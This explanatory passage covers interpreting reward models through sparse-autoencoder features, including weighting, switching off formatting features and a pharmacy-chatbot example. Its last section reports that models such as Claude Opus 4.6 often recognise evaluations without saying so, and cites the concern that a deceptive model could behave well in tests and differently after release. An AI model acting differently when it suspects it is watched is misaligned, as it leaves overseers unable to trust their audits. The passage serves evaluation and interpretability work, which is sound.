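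$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i w_i$$

Here $z_i$ is how strongly feature *i* is active, $w_i$ is the weight that the reward model has learned for it, and *M* is the number of features. Suppose a pharmacy answer activates "asks about the reader's circumstances" at 3 with a weight of 0.4, and "refers the reader to a professional" at 2 with a weight of 0.5. These features contribute 1.2 and 1.0 points, so the developer could see that "ask your pharmacist" adds nearly as much to the score as asking about the reader's circumstances. The largest version of SARM scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 on a standard benchmark, 73.6 against 72.3, so making the score readable doesn't necessarily make it less accurate.

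The feature names need checking, however. GPT-4o wrote them after reading texts that activated each feature. One positively weighted feature is named "ethical considerations", but its example texts include the stock closing phrase "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A developer who read only the name might think the model rewarded ethics when it was partly rewarding a polite ending.

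### Switching a feature off

Finding a feature shows that the network represents something, but not that the score depends on it. To test that, researchers alter the feature and see whether the score changes. This is similar to testing with a counterfactual pair, except that they edit the network's activations instead of the text.

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 blog post, reports that a reward model gave a correct answer a higher score when "Thank you. No problem!" was added to it. The post identifies four features that responded to these words. Switching them off lowered the score, which confirmed that they contributed to it, but usually not to the level of the plain answer, so other features must also have raised it. A reader asked whether this required a sparse autoencoder, since a developer could notice the phrase in high-scoring answers and test it by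 editing the text. Editing is probably enough for a correlate as obvious as "ask your pharmacist".

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the method to make six reward models less sensitive to formatting. They wrote 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one formatted and one plain, and looked for features that consistently responded to the formatting. They then switched off the ten strongest features and tested the models on RM-Bench, where formatting usually favours the better answer in easy cases, the worse one in hard cases and neither in normal cases.

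| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models, unchanged | 88% | 74% | 46% |
| Average of six models, formatting features off | 83% | 73% | 54% |
| Tulu alone, unchanged | 92% | 74% | 34% |
| Tulu, formatting features off | 86% | 74% | 44% |
| Tulu, features chosen for a different model off | 54% | 63% | 62% |

The drop on easy cases is a good sign, because the models had been getting some of them right thanks to the formatting and no longer had that help. The small change on normal cases suggests that they could still judge content about as well as before.

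The last row shows why it helps to switch features off as well as look at what they respond to. The researchers had chosen these features for a reward model called Skywork, and the features responded to formatting in Tulu too. But switching them off lowered Tulu's score on normal cases by just over 10 points. Formatting can't help on those cases, so Tulu must have been using the features for something else as well. A developer who had only looked at the features might have expected the same effect in both models. A report covering only the hard cases would have ranked this version best.

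Zhang and colleagues tested SARM by changing the weight of a feature linked to safety. The scores of safe answers to safety questions rose, while other scores hardly moved. Under SARM's formula, changing the weight can only affect the scores of answers that activate the feature, so the experiment mainly shows that the feature was active in the safe answers. It doesn't show that the feature represents safety, since a feature that detects a stock phrase common in safe answers could produce the same result.

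For the pharmacy rule, the developer would need to find features for the question as well as the phrase. If switching off the phrase features leaves the ranking of her conflict cases unchanged, and switching off the question features reverses it, she has good evidence that the reward model uses the question in those cases. If neither change affects the ranking, she has learned little, because the network may represent the question in features she hasn't found.

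### Models that recognise a test

A chatbot's good behaviour in an audit is weaker evidence if the chatbot can tell it is being audited. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the policy institute IAPS, cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

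A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, and these figures don't show how often recognition changes behaviour. But Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in tests and act differently after release. UK AISI, the same government institute, treats its own results on sabotage cautiously, partly because models increasingly recognise tests. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, some of the strongest models almost never misbehaved, and the researchers couldn't rule out that this was because the models had noticed the test rather than because they were safe.

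When a model may recognise that it is being tested, a pass is less reliable evidence than a failure. A chatbot that forgets to ask about other medicines even when it suspects a test has clearly not learned the rule well. Asking the model to describe its own rules doesn't avoid the problem, because such a question looks even more like a test. Internal evidence helps more. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's activations because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Evaluators could then suppress whatever represents "this is a test" and see whether the behaviour changes. However, as with formatting, the features they suppress may have other functions too.

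A pharmacy chatbot may do better in tests than in real use even if it has no reason to deceive anyone. If the developer's training and test questions are all tidy paragraphs that mention every relevant medicine, the chatbot may have learned to be careful only with questions like those. She should write the audit questions in the style of real messages, with spelling mistakes and missing details. After release, with users' permission, pharmacists can read a random sample of conversations and count how often the chatbot should have asked about other medicines but didn't. If that happens much more often than in the audit, she should trust the conversations over the audit.
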